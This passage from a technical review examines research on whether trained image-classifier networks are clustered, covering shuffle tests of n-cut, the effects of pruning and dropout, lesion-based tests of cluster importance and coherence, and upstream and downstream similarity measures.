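| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

CIFAR-10 is the hardest of the three for a fully connected network, which got about 42% of new images right. Of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout, all ten were less clustered than every one of their copies before pruning, and five were after pruning.

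Pruning was also essential for the plain digit networks, only one of which passed before it. The clothing networks and the networks trained with dropout all passed without pruning. Within each setting, n-cut appeared unrelated to accuracy, so it is no more useful for identifying the better networks than $Q$ was on the Japanese municipalities.

### A very low p-value can go with a tiny effect

One of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout had an n-cut of 2.198 before pruning. Its shuffled copies averaged 2.238, with a standard deviation of only 0.002. The network was therefore about 20 standard deviations below their average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the share of edge weight leaving a cluster was only slightly lower in the network, at 55% compared with 56% in the copies.

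The p-value depends on how much the copies differ from one another. A copy of a large network averages over hundreds of thousands of randomly placed weights, so all its copies have nearly the same n-cut, and even a slight departure from it counts as significant. The test is therefore good at detecting that an arrangement is not random, but gives little information about how well separated the clusters are. The 2020 paper describes its networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". By contrast, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) calls image classifiers "often highly clusterable". Many of these networks are consistently more clustered than their copies, which fits that phrase better than the size of the difference does.

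### The verdict depends on the number of clusters

Most pruned digit and clothing networks pass with 4, 7, 10 or 12 clusters, but none pass with two. Digit networks trained without dropout had an n-cut of 0.333, compared with 0.330 for their copies. Filan conjectures that the main results hold for any number of clusters that is neither very small nor close to the number of units.

The layout of the network offers a likely explanation for the failure at two. The inputs and the first hidden layer share 784 × 256 connections, about half the total, while the first and second hidden layers share only 256 × 256. Suppose all the weights were equally strong and one cut the network between the first and second hidden layers. The n-cut would be

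$$\frac{65{,}536}{466{,}944}+\frac{65{,}536}{332{,}800}\approx 0.34$$

This is almost exactly the value that Filan and colleagues observed, so spectral clustering is probably separating the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling weights within each layer doesn't affect that separation, which would show only that the network has layers. With more clusters, the algorithm has to divide the layers themselves, so the arrangement of the weights starts to matter.

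CIFAR-10 shows the opposite pattern. In the 2020 paper, nine of the ten networks trained without dropout passed the test for being more clustered than chance when divided into two clusters, but only one passed with four or seven, and two with ten. The result therefore depends on how many clusters the researcher chooses.

### Convolutional networks give mixed results

Filan and colleagues repeated the digit and clothing experiments with small convolutional networks that had three convolutional layers of 64 channels each. Most of these networks were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. Pruning had increased relative clusterability in fully connected networks, but it did not do so here. An L1 penalty lowered the n-cut, but not relative to the shuffled copies. Only an L2 penalty without pruning lowered the n-cut both in absolute terms and relative to the copies.

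Without pruning, versions of VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, were no more clustered after training on CIFAR-10 in colour than before. With pruning, they were more clustered than their copies if they had been trained with dropout, with or without an L2 penalty. Dropout is standard for this network but pruning is not, so most VGG networks in use would not meet both conditions.

The largest networks did better. Filan and colleagues downloaded six models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies. All six were more clustered than nearly all of their copies, though often by small margins. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, while its copies averaged 4.185. The share of weight leaving its cluster was 34.4% in ResNet-50 and 34.9% in the copies.

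ResNet-50's share of 34% is well below the 74% of the digit networks, but the copies score almost as well as the trained network. This is strong evidence that ResNet-50's low n-cut comes mainly from the sizes of its layers and weights and hardly at all from how training arranged them. For the same reason, n-cuts from different architectures are not comparable. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, noted in 2021 that ResNet-50 had one of the best scores in the paper and that it was unclear how to interpret it. Interpretation was harder partly because the clustering was less stable in such large networks, so Filan and colleagues restarted k-means from 100 random positions instead of the usual ten.

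Filan and colleagues also made fully connected networks more clustered by adding a penalty or by grouping the initial weights, though grouping the initial weights had much less effect in convolutional networks. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) have since taken up the idea of training for clusterability in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*.

### Fitting the data matters, even if the data are noise

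One possible reason trained networks end up more clustered than their copies is that the training algorithm pushes weights into clusters whatever the network learns. To test this, Filan and colleagues replaced the images with random pixels and the labels with random digits. In two of the experiments, the networks trained on 60,000 such images and learned nothing. In another, they trained on only 3,000, always in the same order, and could memorise the labels. The table gives the results without dropout, again with 12 clusters.

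| Random images | Accuracy on training data | n-cut before pruning | n-cut after pruning | n-cut, shuffled | Networks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000, normal training | 10% | 10.29 | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000, trained for 1,000 epochs | 10% | 10.27 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000, memorised | 100% | 10.09 | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

Networks that learned nothing were no more clustered than chance, even after 1,000 epochs. With four clusters, however, a few of the 1,000-epoch networks in the 2020 paper were more clustered than chance, a result the paper calls somewhat ambiguous. All the networks that memorised the labels were more clustered than chance, as were six of the ten trained with dropout, most of which failed to memorise much. Filan concludes that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorisation, not an automatic result of training.

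These results also weaken the link between clusters and functions. Random pixels with random labels contain no strokes, shapes or other parts that a group of units could specialise in. Yet the memorising networks had a slightly lower n-cut than the digit networks and a larger gap to their shuffled copies (0.40 against 0.30). Passing the shuffle test is therefore not evidence that a network has divided a task into meaningful parts. Different clusters may have memorised different images, but an n-cut cannot show whether they did.

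de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, describe a way in which training could arrange weights regardless of the task. For each unit, they compute the share of its layer's incoming weight that it receives and the share of the outgoing weight that it sends. Their theory predicts that a network starting from small, nearly uniform weights is unstable. A unit with slightly stronger connections than its neighbours tends to gain more, at their expense, and strong units in one layer become strongly connected to strong units in the next. The result is a channel of well-connected units running from input to output. They found such channels in networks trained on four unrelated datasets, among them handwritten digits, the quality of white wine and house prices in California.

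Shuffling would destroy a channel like this, so such a channel could make a trained network differ from its shuffled copies even if the network isn't divided into sub-tasks. But de Jong and colleagues did not measure n-cuts, and a single channel might not lower them. They also found no channels in networks whose final accuracy was below 20%, which is consistent with the finding that networks trained on unlearnable noise resemble their shuffled copies.

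### What pruning contributes

Another possible explanation is that the pattern of connections left by pruning is clustered, whatever the values of the remaining weights. To check this, Filan and colleagues made copies of the networks and shuffled only the non-zero weights, which kept the pattern of connections the same.

With dropout and four clusters, the digit networks in the 2020 paper had an average n-cut of 1.84. The average was 1.90 for copies that kept the pattern of surviving connections but shuffled their weights, and 2.04 for fully shuffled copies. The pattern therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the trained networks and the fully shuffled copies, and the strengths of the connections account for the rest. For the clothing networks, the pattern accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

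The results are less clear for networks trained without dropout. The paper states that its networks were in all cases more clustered than their pattern of connections would predict, but its detailed results do not support this. For each of the ten clothing networks, between 3% and 25% of the copies that kept its pattern were at least as clustered. Seven of the ten digit networks were more clustered than all their copies, but in nine of the ten the pattern itself was less clustered than a random one.

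A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter objected that pruning is uncommon in practice and seems close to clustering by definition, since both involve removing weak connections. One of the paper's authors replied that a sparse network need not be clustered; expander graphs, for example, have very few edges but don't divide cleanly into clusters. The author added that the pruned networks were more clustered than random networks with equally many zero weights. This answers the circularity objection but leaves open whether the findings apply to the unpruned networks in everyday use.

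### Do tasks with separate parts produce more clusters?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. If so, networks trained on tasks that can be split into parallel parts should be more clustered.

In the "halves" task, each image contained two digits squeezed side by side. In one version, the digits came from different, randomly chosen classes, and the network had to report the last digit of their sum, so a 7 and an 8 gave 5. A network could do this by recognising each half separately and then combining the results. In the control version, both halves showed the same digit, and the network had to name it. Both versions were also made with images of clothing.

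Networks trained on different halves were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies than those trained on matching halves, but their n-cuts were no lower. Different halves were also harder to classify, with accuracy of about 92% for digits and 71% to 72% for clothing, compared with 99% and 93% to 94% for matching halves. The random-data experiments show that clusterability depends on what a network learns, so the difference in clustering cannot be confidently attributed to parallel processing. The n-cut also doesn't show whether any cluster handled the left half or the right one.

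Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole input, so placing two images side by side would not lead them to use separate channels for each. Filan and colleagues therefore stacked the two images in separate input channels, like the colours of a photograph. Networks trained on different images were somewhat more clustered than those trained on matching ones, both in absolute terms and relative to their copies.

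The clearest passes came from a task without images. A network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to produce 512 outputs, one for each polynomial formed by adding some of the nine terms $1, x, y, x^2, xy, y^2, x^2y, xy^2$ and $x^2y^2$. Each term other than the constant appears in half of the outputs, so an efficient network might compute each term once in its own group of units and reuse it. After pruning, the average n-cut was 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the shuffled copies, and all five networks passed. This gap of 1.29 is over four times that of the plain digit networks. But two thirds of the edge weight still connected units in different clusters, and without a control task that had as many outputs but no shared terms, it is unclear whether the shared terms caused the clustering.

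The last of these experiments went against the hypothesis that clusters come from different regions of the network specialising in different kinds of image. Filan and colleagues invented a dataset called LINES, in which the network counts white vertical lines on a black background, and mixed it with the handwritten digits. If the hypothesis were right, networks trained on the mixture should have had lower n-cuts than networks trained on either dataset alone, but their n-cuts fell in between. Without dropout, the n-cut was 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. For the mixture, it was 7.96 when each label covered images of both kinds, and 8.26 when lines had labels 0 to 4 and digits had labels 5 to 9. The order was the same with dropout.

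The 2020 paper also mixed digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, and these mixtures gave lower n-cuts, as predicted. With four clusters and no dropout, the n-cut was 2.00 for digits and 2.06 for photographs, but 1.82 for the mixture with shared labels and 1.59 for the mixture with separate ones. The paper suggested that these mixtures might be more typical of natural data, since LINES is so artificial, but drew no conclusion. The later accounts include only the mixtures with LINES. Overall, the results do not support the idea that mixing kinds of input reliably produces clusters, and Filan describes the findings on datasets as ambiguous and not predicted by any simple theory.

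### What weights alone can show about function

Researchers can compute the n-cut from the weights without running the network, so the result does not depend on a choice of test images. A low n-cut also roughly limits how much signal can pass directly between clusters, if activations on both sides are similar in size.

That proviso matters because the same computation can have many different weight graphs. For example, a rectified linear unit passes on positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying such a hidden unit's bias and incoming weights by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, makes its activation ten times larger but leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

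In the six-unit network, rescaling $a_2$ in this way raises the n-cut of the split into $a$-units and $b$-units from 0.5 to 0.67. That split is no longer the best one, because grouping $a_1$, $b_1$ and $a_2$ against the other three units now gives 0.41, although the network computes exactly what it did before. Filan and colleagues correct for such rescaling when they train networks to be clusterable, because a network could otherwise lower its n-cut without becoming more modular. Their main comparisons use the trained weights without adjusting them.

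A weight also shows only how strongly one unit *could* affect another. If a unit is almost never active on real images, its strong outgoing weights count fully towards the n-cut but carry hardly any information. Learning what a cluster contributes requires running the network, for instance with lesions. Filan says that the clusterability results alone had yet to demonstrate any functional relevance. The 2020 paper warns that mistaking such limited insight for real transparency could create a false sense of safety.

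## Whether the clusters do distinct jobs

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tests whether clusters do distinct jobs, which the n-cut does not measure. The researchers clustered the hidden units of image classifiers, switched the clusters off, searched for images that excite them, and compared the results with those for random groups of units. Filan's thesis presents the study as a follow-up to the shuffle tests.

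Hod and colleagues call a network locally specialised if particular groups of units perform comprehensible sub-tasks. Only a person can judge whether a sub-task is comprehensible, and nobody has time to inspect every group in a large network. The researchers therefore looked for proxies that a computer can measure.

### From an ideal network to importance and coherence

They start from an imaginary, perfectly modular network that meets three conditions:

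1. The network needs every sub-task in order to perform well.
2. Only one group of units performs each sub-task.
3. Each group performs only one sub-task.

If the first two conditions hold, switching off a group lowers performance, because the network needs what the group does and cannot get it elsewhere. Hod and colleagues call such a group important. If the third condition holds and units detect features in the input, then all the units in a group should respond to features relevant to the group's one sub-task. They call such a group coherent.

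This argument shows that ideal modules would be important and coherent. It doesn't follow that important and coherent groups are modules, which is what a researcher needs to establish, and real modules can also fail the tests.

If two separate clusters both detect wheels, each is a functional module, but the second condition fails. When either is switched off, the other still detects wheels, so both have an importance near zero. Lan and colleagues' cat-and-dog classifier had two groups a little like this.

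Redundancy has the opposite effect when the copies share a cluster. Suppose a layer has six units, made up of three pairs of exact duplicates, and each pair forms a cluster. Switching off a cluster removes one feature completely, whereas a random pair of units contains both copies of the same feature only one time in five. The clusters therefore look more important than most random pairs, and they are perfectly coherent, but each contains only a unit and its duplicate.

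Several classes can share a module. If cars, trucks and buses all depend on one group of wheel detectors, the group is important, and it is coherent in the sense that its units respond to the same shapes. But lesioning it harms all three classes, so a test that looks for damage to a single class could miss it. A group that performs two unrelated sub-tasks is not a true module, but losing it can do more harm than losing a group with one job, so it may score higher on importance. Only a low coherence score would distinguish it from a true module.

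### Four partitions and their random counterparts

Hod and colleagues trained five networks of each of three kinds: fully connected digit classifiers, small convolutional digit classifiers, and VGG networks with 13 convolutional layers for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The digit classifiers had the same hidden layers as those in the shuffle tests. The team also downloaded one copy each of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, all trained on ImageNet.

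Hod and colleagues partitioned each network in four ways, using either a weight graph or a similarity graph and clustering either the whole network or one layer at a time. The edges of the similarity graph are squared Spearman correlations. A Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of raw values, so it captures any consistently rising or falling relationship, even a curved one. They computed it from each unit's sum before the rectifier sets negative values to zero, because they expected the size of a negative sum to carry information too. Their similarity graphs can join units in different layers, unlike those of Lange and colleagues.

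Spectral clustering then divided each network into 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet networks. To cluster a single layer, Hod and colleagues used only its connections to neighbouring layers and chose the same number of clusters as the whole-network partition had in that layer.

Layers at different depths tend to represent different things, so the study splits every cluster that spans several layers into one subcluster per layer and runs all its tests on these subclusters. It therefore never switches off a whole chain of units running from early layers to late ones, although clustering the whole weight graph can find such chains.

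For every subcluster they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. This is the control that was missing from Lan and colleagues' lesions of a digit classifier. Staying within the layer matters too, since some layers tolerate damage better than others. They left out subclusters with only one unit and those that filled a layer. Four measurements followed:

- **Accuracy drop.** They set all weights into and out of the group to zero and recorded the fall in accuracy on test images. This measures importance.
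- **Class range.** They computed the same drop for each class separately and subtracted the smallest from the largest. A lesion that costs 40 points on one digit and nothing on another has a range of at least 40.
- **Visualisation score.** They adjusted the pixels of an image over 100 steps to make the group's activations as large as possible in absolute value, and recorded the total. A high score suggests that one image can excite the whole group.
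- **Output entropy.** They fed this image to the network and measured how widely its answer spread over the classes. Low entropy means that the image looks to the network like one particular class.

The last three measure coherence. Class range and entropy measure it with respect to class labels, while the visualisation score allows for any feature an image can contain.

### Two summaries that can disagree

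Hod and colleagues rank each subcluster against its 19 random groups. There are 20 possible ranks, which become percentiles $p$ from 0.025 (better than all the random groups) to 0.975 (worse than all of them). For a network with $n$ subclusters, the Fisher statistic is

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

If the subclusters were no different from random groups, $F$ would be about 0.98. A subcluster in first place adds 3.69 to the sum and one in last place adds 0.03, so a few outstanding subclusters outweigh many poor ones. If half the subclusters came first and half came last, $F$ would be 1.86. If every subcluster beat 12 of its 19 random groups, $F$ would be 0.98, the same as chance.

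From $F$ they calculate a p-value for each network, combine the p-values of the five networks of each kind, and correct for the large number of tests. Corrected p-values of up to 0.025 count as significant. The calculation treats subclusters as independent, which is not quite right because subclusters in the same layer divide up the same units. This matters mostly for the borderline results, because many of the others have p-values below one in a million.

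The effect measure is meant to describe the typical subcluster. If $x$ is a subcluster's value and $\mu$ is the average for its random groups, the measure is the mean of

$$\frac{2x}{x+\mu}$$

over all subclusters. It lies between 0 and 2, and a subcluster that equals the random average scores 1. But the scale is lopsided. A subcluster that does no damage scores 0, while one that does twice the average damage scores only 1.33. If half the subclusters did no damage and half did twice the average, they would do exactly as much damage on average as the random groups, and yet the effect measure would be 0.67. Even random groups would score below 1 if their damage varied a lot. A value below 1 is therefore weak evidence that clusters matter less than random groups, while a value above 1 is good evidence that they matter more.

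### Some clusters matter a great deal, but the typical one may not

The table gives the Fisher statistic for the accuracy drop, followed by the effect measure.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 / 1.12 | 2.05 / 1.06 | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.69 / 0.93 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10 / 0.81 | 1.73 / 1.08 | 1.46 / 0.94 |
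| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.15 / 0.81 | 1.40 / 0.93 | 1.56 / 0.96 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 2.15 / 1.17 | 1.89 / 1.13 | 1.66 / 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.29 / 0.97 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 1.31 / 0.98 |

Nineteen of the 20 Fisher statistics are significantly above chance, all except the 1.10 for the small convolutional networks. Every kind of network therefore has more subclusters of high importance than random grouping would produce. This includes the small convolutional networks and the VGG networks for CIFAR-10, even though most networks of these kinds did no better than their shuffled copies on n-cut without pruning. A partition can evidently pick out important groups even in a network that is hardly clustered.

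Only five of the effect measures are more than two standard errors above 1, and four of these belong to VGG-16. VGG-16's highest value, 1.21, corresponds to a lesion about one and a half times as damaging as the average random one. But there was only one VGG-16 network, so the result could be specific to its trained weights.

When the Fisher statistic is high but the effect measure is not, Hod and colleagues conclude that the partition has found some specialised groups, although the typical group is unremarkable, and they count this as a success. The clearest example is the CIFAR-10 networks with the whole-network weight partition, which have a Fisher statistic of 1.50 and an effect measure of 0.68. These networks resemble the invented case in which half the subclusters do nothing and half do double damage.

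Something other than specialisation could also produce this pattern. A partition that put a layer's influential units in some clusters and its idle units in others would do so, whether or not the influential units shared a job. Lan and colleagues' partition of the cat-and-dog classifier did roughly that. de Jong and colleagues found that strong units tend to connect to strong units in the next layer, which suggests how clustering by weights could do it too. The random groups match the subclusters in size and layer but not in total weight, so the study does not distinguish between the two explanations. Random groups of equally strong units would be a stricter test.

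The number of clusters made less difference here than it did to the shuffle test. With 8, 12 and 16 clusters, the CIFAR-10 networks had Fisher statistics for importance of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.50 under whole-network clustering by weights, and 1.77, 1.57 and 1.56 under within-layer clustering by activations.

### Coherent in features but not in classes

The next table gives the same two figures for the visualisation score. Hod and colleagues ran this test on VGG-19 instead of ResNet-18.

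| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.32 / 1.00 | 1.21 / 1.02 | 1.34 / 1.02 | 1.36 / 1.03 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 1.00 | 1.09 / 0.93 | 1.05 / 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 2.34 / 1.33 | 2.67 / 1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 / 1.04 | 1.90 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.07 | 1.85 / 1.06 |
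| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 / 1.06 | 2.23 / 1.10 | 1.87 / 1.05 | 2.01 / 1.08 |

Fifteen of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant. The typical subcluster does better here than on importance, with 14 effect measures more than two standard errors above 1. Most of the differences are small, however. In the two large ImageNet networks, the typical subcluster scored between 9% and 22% above the random average. The CIFAR-10 networks clustered by activations scored much higher, at about twice the random average. Hod and colleagues report evidence of both importance and coherence in each network, but none of the four partitions of the small convolutional networks passed this test.

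The score also only loosely measures whether a group's units detect a shared feature. It adds up raw activations, so a group with large incoming weights can score highly even if its units detect unrelated things. Because it uses absolute values, an image counts as exciting a unit even when it drives the unit's sum far below zero and the rectifier outputs zero.

The results of the two tests for class labels were mostly not significant. Only two of the 20 Fisher statistics for class range were significant, both in the CIFAR-10 networks clustered by weights. Four of the 20 for output entropy were significant, none above 1.23. In VGG-16 the statistics for class range were between 0.49 and 0.70, well below chance, so lesions of its subclusters spread damage more evenly across the classes than random lesions did. Its subclusters were also the most reliably important of any network's.

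The exception in the CIFAR-10 networks is weaker evidence of specialization than it looks. Under the whole-network weight partition, class range had a Fisher statistic of 2.12 but an effect measure of only 0.41. A lesion that has no effect has a range of zero, while a very damaging one can easily have a large range even if the lesioned units are not specialized for any class. The split between influential and idle groups that might explain the importance results could therefore also explain this one.

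Clusters may not need to specialise in classes. Hod and colleagues mention earlier manual work that found units for windows, wheels and car bodies feeding into a car detector. Trucks also have wheels and windows, so a cluster of units for such parts would not be specific to one class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, call it an open question whether individual units must respond differently to different classes for a network to learn its task. But Filan sees some tension between a lack of class specialisation and the common view that units represent features people would recognise, since some of those features should matter more for some classes than for others. The Fisher statistic also combines all layers, so a few class-specific clusters near the output could go undetected among many general ones in earlier layers.

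### A case where the clusters had a recognisable role

An appendix to the study comes closer to identifying what clusters do, again using the "halves" task of adding two digits shown side by side.

Hod and colleagues clustered the first hidden layer of fully connected networks trained on this task. For each unit, they made a picture of how strongly its activation correlated with each input pixel across the test images. They flipped the sign of any picture that ran opposite to the others in its cluster, so that the pictures would not cancel out, and then averaged them. Almost all the clusters depended mainly on one half of the image. Random groups of the same size were less one-sided in all four partitions.

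This is the study's most direct evidence that clusters can match parts of a task, but Hod and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. They didn't measure how one-sided the clusters were or check whether switching off a "left" cluster makes the network worse at reading the left digit. The first layer is also the easiest place to find such a division, because its units receive the pixels directly, and clustering a weight graph that includes the pixels will tend to group units that draw on the same pixels.

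Later layers must combine the two digits. Hod and colleagues describe a layer of 100 units that could do this, with one unit for each possible pair of digits. Each unit has a bias of −1 and two incoming weights of 1, so it becomes active only if both of its digits are present. Every unit depends on both sides, so it would make no sense to split the layer into left and right.

### Weights did about as well as activations

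Clustering by activations did not give consistently better results than clustering by weights, even though a weight graph contains no information about how the network behaves on real images. The weight partitions did better on importance, with an average Fisher statistic of 1.66 against 1.55 for the activation partitions. The activation partitions did better on the visualisation score, averaging 1.74 against 1.49, but the whole difference comes from the CIFAR-10 networks. Without those networks, both average 1.55. Clustering one layer at a time was not clearly better or worse than clustering the whole network.

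This is encouraging for anyone who has a network's weights but not its training data. The visualisation test also somewhat favours clustering by activations. A single artificial image can probably drive together units whose activations rise and fall together on real images, so the activation partitions come close to selecting for the property the test measures.

Hod and colleagues compare clustering by activations with clustering by weights to argue that their results are not due only to redundant units. Clustering by activations should be especially good at grouping duplicate units, yet it did not reliably produce more important or more coherent groups. This argument is reasonable for most of the networks but weakest for the CIFAR-10 networks, where the activation partitions were far more coherent than the weight partitions. Hod and colleagues trained those networks with dropout, which encourages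 a network to store the same information in several units.

Their second argument relies on CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer duplicates. They report that these networks were often more important and coherent. But the lesion and visualisation tables give the same figures for these networks in every partition. Two different experiments are very unlikely to produce identical figures, so one set is probably a copying error.

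The small standard errors suggest that the figures belong to the visualisation test. If so, the effect measures for the activation partitions fell from 1.33 and 1.38 with dropout and the penalty to 1.03 and 1.05 without them, and all four Fisher statistics also fell. Redundancy would then explain much of the unusual coherence in the regularised networks, the opposite of what the comparison was supposed to show.

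### Using the tests to choose what to study

Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen networks. A large classifier can have hundreds of subclusters, and a researcher who wants to study some by hand needs to know where to begin. The tests need no human judgement, so a computer can run them on every subcluster and list those that beat all their random groups.

Such a list would include false positives, because a random group has a one in 20 chance of ranking first among 20. About ten of 200 subclusters would therefore rank first by chance. Comparing the leading candidates with more random groups would remove many of these. Candidates that are both important and coherent deserve attention first, since a set of influential but unrelated units could pass the lesion test without being coherent.

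The screening doesn't show what any of the groups computes. A large accuracy drop means the network relies on the group for something, and a high visualisation score means some image activates it, but neither identifies the sub-task. Hod and colleagues acknowledge this and add that importance and coherence may not reliably indicate a function that people can understand. The 2022 workshop version, by Casper and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that image classifiers are often "locally specialized", meaning that they have distinct, highly interconnected groups of units that perform sub-tasks. The tests support the weaker claim that some groups matter more, or are easier to activate together, than random groups.

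The tests also don't measure how the clusters work together. A cluster can be important because it does a job of its own or because many other clusters depend on it, and lesioning it doesn't distinguish between the two. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that clustering by weights or by gradients did not help with modularity across clusters.

Filan wrote in 2024 that the clusters play some functional role but that the role was unclear. He suggested using finer automatic measures, inspecting the clusters by hand, and asking large language models to describe what a cluster responds to. Another approach is to start from a known sub-task and search for the weights it needs, as researchers do with learned weight masks.

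## Grouping units by what drives them and by what they affect

Hod and colleagues' similarity graphs joined two units if their activations rose and fell together. Such units respond to similar images, but they may affect different outputs. Grouping units by the outputs they affect would be just as reasonable. Lange and colleagues tested whether the two approaches produce the same clusters. They call a measure of similarity upstream if it depends on what drives the units, and downstream if it depends on what the units affect.

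### Four measures of similarity

All four measures compare two units, $i$ and $j$, in the same hidden layer, using $K$ test images. The first upstream measure is the absolute covariance of their activations:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\right)\left(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\right)\right|$$

Here $h_i(x_k)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on image $x_k$, and $\bar h_i$ is its average over all images. The covariance is high if the two units tend to be active on the same images, or if one tends to be active when the other is not.

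The second upstream measure, input sensitivity, compares how the two units react to a small change in each pixel $x_p$:

$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

The two upstream measures can differ. For example, one unit might detect the top bar of a 7 and another its stem. Both are active on 7s, so they covary, but they are sensitive to different pixels.

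Output sensitivity, the first downstream measure, has the same form, with the network's ten class scores $y_o$ in place of the pixels. It is high if small changes in the two units' activations alter the same scores:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{o}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

The last measure uses the loss $L$, the error that training minimises:

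$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

The first derivative, $\partial L/\partial h_i$, gives the change in error when unit $i$ becomes slightly more active. The second derivative shows how much that change depends on unit $j$'s activity, so it is large if, for example, each unit can make up for the other. The matrix of these second derivatives is the Hessian. Researchers usually compute it for a network's weights, but Lange and colleagues compute it for the activations.

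Each measure also has a normalised version:

$$\hat S_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}}{\max\left(\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}},\,\varepsilon\right)}$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Normalising turns the covariance into an absolute correlation. Without normalisation, a few units with very variable activations can dominate the graph, but normalising also discards the size of the variation, which may matter for how the network works. Lange and colleagues therefore used both normalised and unnormalised versions, for eight measures in total.

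### Same inputs, different outputs

A small example shows how upstream and downstream measures can disagree. A network receives two independent binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equal to 1 half the time. Its first output should be positive if both inputs are 1, and its second if at least one is. Hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ copy $x_1$, while $h_3$ and $h_4$ copy $x_2$. The first output is $h_1 + h_3 - 1.5$, and the second is $h_2 + h_4 - 0.5$.

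Both upstream measures group $h_1$ with $h_2$ and $h_3$ with $h_4$, because the units in each pair always have the same activation. Output sensitivity instead groups $h_1$ with $h_3$ and $h_2$ with $h_4$, as does the Hessian if the loss is the sum of a separate error for each output. Each partition has a $Q$ of 0.5 on its own similarity graph and −0.5 on the other. Both partitions are valid, since the first groups units by the signal they carry and the second by the output they affect.

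The weight graph gives no basis for choosing between grouping by input and grouping by output. All its edges have weight 1, and they form a ring that runs from $x_1$ through $h_1$, $y_1$, $h_3$, $x_2$, $h_4$, $y_2$ and $h_2$ back to $x_1$. There are four ways to cut the ring into two chains of four nodes, and each gives an n-cut of 0.5. Two of these cuts group the hidden units by input and the other two by output.

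### The search and the networks

For each measure, Lange and colleagues search for the partition of a layer with the highest $Q$. They start with all units in one cluster and split it in two with an eigenvector, much as in spectral clustering. They then split the resulting clusters again, keeping only the splits that raise $Q$. Finally, they run a random search that moves one unit at a time, usually to a cluster that raises $Q$ but occasionally to one that lowers it slightly, so that the search doesn't get stuck too early.

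The search rarely returned more than six clusters in a layer of 64 units. Untrained networks had about as many, so Lange and colleagues suspect that the number depends more on the images than on the training.

All the networks were fully connected classifiers of MNIST digits. Three experiments varied the strength of one kind of regularisation at a time:

| Experiment | Hidden layers | L2 settings | L1 settings | Dropout settings | Runs per setting | Networks trained |
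|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2 of 64 units | 9 | 7 | 14 | 9 | 270 |
| Wider | 2 of 256 units | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 45 |
| Deeper | 5 of 64 units | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 45 |

The L2 penalty ranged from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$ and the L1 penalty from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$. Dropout switched off between 5% and 70% of units in the main experiment, and between 10% and 60% in the other two. Lange and colleagues discarded networks with a test accuracy below 80%, which occurred only with extreme regularisation and removed 21 of the 270 in the main experiment. For comparison, they clustered 100 untrained networks of each architecture. (The earlier preprint, which covered only the main experiment, used 500.)

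### Dropout raises Q by making units redundant

Before running the experiments, Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many units, L2 to have little effect, L1 to raise $Q$ by removing weights between groups, and all eight measures to give similar results. All four predictions were wrong to some degree.

Dropout raised $Q$ far more than the L1 or L2 penalty did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. L2 raised it modestly, and L1 had a surprisingly weak effect. The two penalties left similar numbers of weights near zero, which may be why their effects were similar.

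$Q$ can rise because a layer splits into more clusters or because the contrast between clusters increases. The number of clusters hardly changed with dropout, so the contrast must have increased. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the units in each cluster behave like near-copies, perhaps so that one can supply the information when another is off. They suggest this redundancy may also explain why dropout lowers the n-cut.

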